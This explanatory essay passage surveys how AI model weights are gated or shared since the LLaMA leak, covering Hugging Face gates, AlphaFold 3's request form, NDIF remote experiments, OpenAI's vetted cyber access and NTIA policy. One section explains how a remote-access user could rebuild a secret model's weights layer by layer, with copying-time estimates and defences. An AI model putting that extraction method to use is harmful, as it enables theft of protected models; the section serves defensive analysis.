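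In 2025 Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old start-up founder, in charge of reviving Meta's AI work. Pineau, who had led Llama's release, left and became chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere. She still argued that openness was essential to AI's future on a podcast from Amii, a Canadian AI institute.

Under Wang, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called it the company's most credible AI model yet. Meta still publishes weights, though, and released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model in August 2026.

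## Who still vets people before handing over model weights?

By 2025 very few developers still read applications before handing over weights. Most of the open-weight models people downloaded that year had no request form, and the standard form on Hugging Face approves everyone automatically. Google DeepMind runs the closest successor to Meta's LLaMA gate, screening people who want the weights of a biology model. Other organisations keep the weights on their own servers and control access to a service.

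### Gated repositories on Hugging Face

A repository is the page and folder that hold a model's files. Any developer can put a gate on one, though the gate is off by default. With the gate on, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a download works like this:

1. The visitor logs in to a Hugging Face account and opens the model's page in a browser.
2. They accept the developer's conditions and agree to share their username and email address. The developer can add other fields, such as company, country or intended use.
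3. Under automatic approval, which is the default, they get the files at once. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it.
4. They download the files in the browser, or give a program an access token, which is a secret code tied to their account.

Hugging Face approves individuals, not whole organisations, so a developer knows more precisely who its recipients are than Meta did with OPT-175B's 668 "entities". A rejected user can't apply again. The developer can block an approved user at any time without warning, but this stops only new downloads.

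Like Meta's download link for LLaMA, a token can leak if a careless user publishes it, but the user can delete the token and the developer can block the user's account. Developers can also block visitors from the European Union. Hugging Face locates visitors by their IP addresses, so a service that hides the address would probably get around the block.

Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a feature that lets organisations on a paid plan cover a whole group of models with one access request. Approval also covers any models the organisation adds to the group later, which may not exist yet.

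Hugging Face says a common purpose of its gates is to give early access to research models before a wider release, much like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Its example from Meta is the first release of Llama 2, when people had to apply on Meta's own website. It doesn't present the gates as a response to the LLaMA leak.

### How many people meet a gate, and how many go round it?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Several of the researchers worked at Hugging Face, which gave them better data than the public has. They paid people to record details about each week's 200 most downloaded models, including whether each had a gate.

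Gated models had almost no downloads up to 2022. Models that required users to accept conditions accounted for 1.0% of downloads in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Models that also required users to share information accounted for another 1.2% in 2025, bringing that year's total to 3.6%. Longpre and colleagues concluded that gating was on the rise. Gating did increase over the whole period, but the share of the more common kind fell in 2025, so it's too early to call this a steady trend.

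The 3.6% probably understates how many people use models that began behind a gate. A gate applies to only one repository, so if someone downloads Llama, compresses it and uploads the result, the new repository has no gate unless they turn one on. Such repackaging has become very common. Three organisations that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. One compressed version of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, had 1.0% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues didn't report how many of these copies were ungated, so the number of people who got Llama without filling in Meta's form is unknown.

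Refusals are just as hard to count. Each developer can download a list of everyone who applied, with the outcome, but outsiders see little except complaints. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Cannot download models*, a user reported that Meta had rejected their request for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. In another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta had apparently approved someone on its own website but refused them on Hugging Face. Another user explained that Meta's employees reviewed these requests by hand and had happened to decide differently.

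So Meta still turns people away, even though its form has mostly become a way to record agreement to the licence. Neither thread gives a reason for the refusal, which might have been due to the applicant's country, a mismatched name or an employee's mistake. The replies suggest that a refusal matters little. One person said the models could be downloaded without permission, but advised against it, and the other suggested using a different model.

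*When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted users' discussions of models on Hugging Face by topic. Permission to access a model came up 85 times, mostly in the form of requests, compared with 61 times for calling a model from code and 60 for deploying one. The access count is a rough measure of how much trouble gates cause, but people who get in at once have no reason to post, so it is a better measure of annoyance than of the share of applicants who fail.

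### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, and how they fit together. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses it to look for new drugs. They described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code or the weights. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work, with limits on which small molecules they could test against a protein.

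Many scientists objected that *Nature* had accepted pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, in place of AlphaFold3's code. In an open letter quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), they complained that turning the outline into working code would take months and that the result would only approximate the original. More than 1,000 people had signed by 28 May, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of biochemists.

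The journal *Nature* defended the restrictions by saying that it considers possible biosecurity implications when deciding whether to insist on code. DeepMind had initially said that a website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report that appears in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

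Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind soon promised on X that academics would be able to download the model within six months. The ASBMB piece welcomed the promise but pointed out that a post on X was not binding. DeepMind narrowly met the deadline. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs announced that the code and weights were available for academic use.

Google DeepMind released the code for *AlphaFold 3* publicly but requires people to request the weights through a form. Google limits access to people at universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies. Applicants give their name, country, employer, work email address and a web page as proof that the employer exists. The decision is "at Google's sole discretion", and Google aims to answer within two or three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a wait of a few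 hours to a few days.

The set-up differs from LLaMA's at several of the points where Meta's controls failed:

| | LLaMA, 2023 | AlphaFold 3, since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A link that worked for anyone who had it | A login through the applicant's Google account |
| Tracing a leak | The applicant's personal link, which a careful leaker could delete | An identifier in each file, unique to the request |
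| Sharing | The licence allowed distribution for the recipient's non-commercial research | Only within the recipient's organisation |
| Leaked copies | Most users had agreed to nothing | The terms allow only weights received directly from Google |

The identifier is the kind of fingerprint that Meta could have given each LLaMA applicant. Google announces it on the form, so it can also deter leaks. Google doesn't say on the form where the identifier is stored, which affects how well it would survive a deliberate leak. A leaker who found a label stored alongside the weights could delete it, but an identifier spread across the weights themselves would be much harder to remove.

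Google also asks applicants whether they plan to share the weights with colleagues, for example on a central computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no and request their own copies. That creates more copies, but Google can trace each one to a single person. A shared copy's identifier would point only to whoever had filled in the form.

The last row of the table is weaker than it looks, because Google, like Meta, would have no contract with someone who downloaded the weights from a torrent.

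Neither the form nor the project page mentions LLaMA. The terms seem to reflect lessons from the leak, but a careful legal department could have written them without it, so any influence is only a guess.

### Is this a gate against misuse?

The AlphaFold 3 form fits the commercial explanation better than the biosecurity one. It excludes drug companies, which compete with Isomorphic Labs, and forbids anyone to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. Applicants don't have to describe their project. According to Boston University, the second page has only the question about sharing, and the last page sets out the terms. Someone at a university who meant to do harm could therefore fill in the form truthfully and pass. Meta, by contrast, gave priority to OPT-175B applicants who explained what they wanted to do.

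Restricting access to known institutions may still deter outsiders, and Google's records would help an investigation afterwards. These measures offer some protection, though a biosecurity expert would probably design them differently.

Google first released the code for *AlphaFold 3* under a non-commercial licence, which the request form still lists. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's project page gave the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A company could now run the program but would have to supply its own weights.

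Several companies had already developed their own models inspired by AlphaFold 3, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source*. Despite its headline, the article explained that AlphaFold 3's release wasn't fully open source. There had been similar confusion about OPT and LLaMA. OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, appeared in 2025. Drug companies adopted it even before its official release, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Five of them agreed to train it further on their private data through a network run by the Berlin company Apheris, without sharing the data with each other.

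AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 both learned from public databases of protein structures. Similarly, RedPajama could set out to copy LLaMA's training data because LLaMA's sources were public. Companies that can't get AlphaFold 3's weights from Google can therefore still train a model of their own. Vetting applicants to prevent misuse would have the same limitation, since it protects very little once an ungated model can do the same job.

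Google has used similar wording for AlphaGenome, a model that analyses DNA. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, the company gives organisations the weights "at its sole discretion", again for non-commercial use. Both examples come from one company, so they are weak evidence that biologists in general are moving towards managed access. They do show that a large developer still considers a request form worthwhile when the users are mostly scientists with institutional addresses and the model has commercial value.

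### Running experiments on someone else's server

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led by Northeastern University in Boston, now lets researchers study the inner workings of large models remotely. The US National Science Foundation gave the university $9 million for the project, which uses the DeltaAI supercomputer, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

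Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, described how it works:

1. A researcher writes an experiment in Python, using a free package called NNsight. The code specifies which part of the model to read or change.
2. NNsight converts the code into an "intervention graph", a description of the researcher's calculations and the points where they connect to the model's own.
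3. The package sends this description to NDIF, where the model is already in memory.
4. NDIF's computers run the model and carry out the researcher's calculations at the chosen points.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that they asked to save.

In one example, setting three numbers inside a middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model to 10 reverses the meaning of its output, so that it writes "lie" instead of "truth".

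Researchers can record activations, change them, compute gradients and run training steps on a copy of the parameters, without affecting anyone else's experiment. Bansal and colleagues' experiment on OPT-66B's attention heads should be possible this way. NDIF users can't open the weights directly. They also can't use closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which NDIF doesn't have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thought companies could adopt the same design for their own models, and Anthropic had already built a similar system for its staff.

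The main benefit of running experiments remotely is lower cost. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internal workings of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on the 57-subject exam, on which LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of running larger models. In their tests with the OPT models, remote experiments were faster than local ones for models with about 3 billion weights or more, largely because researchers did not have to load the model first.

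A gate still applies, because NNsight has to fetch a description of the model from Hugging Face before it can send a request, and the developer controls access to that description. NDIF gives out free keys and describes its models as open for public use, but a researcher whom Meta had rejected on Hugging Face presumably couldn't study Llama through NDIF either.

### Could someone copy the weights through the server?

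The NDIF team describes its system as a way to probe a model "without taking custody of the weights", in *NDIF resilient ecosystem*. This is true of ordinary use, but keeping a file on a server doesn't automatically keep its contents secret. Many parts of a language model simply multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Suppose one of them calculates:

output = 0.5 × a − 1.2 × b

If a user sets the inputs to a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 0.5, the first weight. Swapping the two values gives −1.2, the second weight. A real layer has thousands of inputs, but one test for each input would reveal all of the layer's weights. NNsight lets users set a layer's inputs and save its outputs, so a patient user could in principle rebuild a model piece by piece.

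This hardly matters for NDIF, whose models are already open-weight, but it would matter a great deal to a company that offered the same kind of access to a secret model. The obvious defence is to limit how much data each user can take out, since a copy of the weights is roughly as large as the model. At a hypothetical 1 GB a day, one user would need two weeks to copy the 14 GB LLaMA-7B and more than two years to copy the 810 GB version of Llama 3.1. The company would also have to watch for users working together, because 50 users who pooled their results could copy the larger model in about 16 days, or four if they rounded each weight to 4 bits on the server before saving it.

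Remote access also allows some kinds of misuse. Gradients are as useful to an attacker as to an auditor, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warned that their tools could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. A company offering gradients for a closed model would probably want to vet users, even though none of them could download the weights.

LLaMA seems to have had little influence on NDIF's design. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues justified the design by the cost of running large models and by how little commercial APIs reveal. They cited work by Shevlane and by Casper and colleagues on the need for deeper access.

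### Vetting people for what a model can do

OpenAI now vets some users even though they never download the model's weights. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), it announced a pilot programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. A model that can find a weakness in a program helps both the people who want to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. OpenAI therefore decided to give vetted security professionals fuller use of these abilities, on the principle that access "should scale with trust" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). Applicants to the programme, now called Daybreak, provide identification and explain their professional use, according to *Request Daybreak Access*. They may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. OpenAI admits that this won't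 prevent all misuse, and an approved customer could still lie about a target or lend someone an account. But the customer can't leak the weights, and OpenAI can cut them off. The programme resembles the early GPT-3 API more than the LLaMA request form. OpenAI's stated reason for it is the risk of cyberattacks, so any connection with the LLaMA leak is an inference.

### Developers who ask nothing

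OpenAI also released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 without vetting anyone. NDIF hosts the 20-billion-weight version, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. OpenAI had refused to release GPT-3's weights, but it was now giving some models to everyone while checking the identity of people who wanted the full cyber abilities of others. It seems to decide based on each model's capabilities, and to keep vetting for the models whose misuse worries it most. The LLaMA leak seems unlikely to be the cause, since the leak of one model is no reason to give away another.

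Competition gives developers another reason to drop the form. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, together took 14% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, while the American share fell to 15.8%. Over 96% of all downloads that year involved no gate. A developer that makes researchers wait three days for an answer can easily lose them to one that doesn't. In 2023 LLaMA had few rivals that people could run at home, so applicants put up with Meta's form or looked for the torrent, but by 2025 they could pick another model.

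### The US government's position

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on powerful models whose weights are widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out the three options it considered: restrict the weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept or promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring and concluded that the government should not restrict the weights of models then available.

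NTIA (2024) presented this as support for open-weight models, which it said broadened access for small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals. Its reasoning was more cautious. It found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions, but did not conclude that the risk was low. Kapoor and colleagues had reached a similar view of the research a few months earlier. NTIA also wanted the government to collect better evidence and keep the option of restricting "certain future classes of model weights" if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

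LLaMA was a natural case for such a study, since the leak had made a capable model available to anyone without producing much documented harm. But the agency cited the general lack of evidence, and how much the leak influenced it can only be inferred.

The recommendation let developers choose whether to vet applicants. It also depends on the government acting before a dangerous model is released, because a later restriction could apply only to future models.
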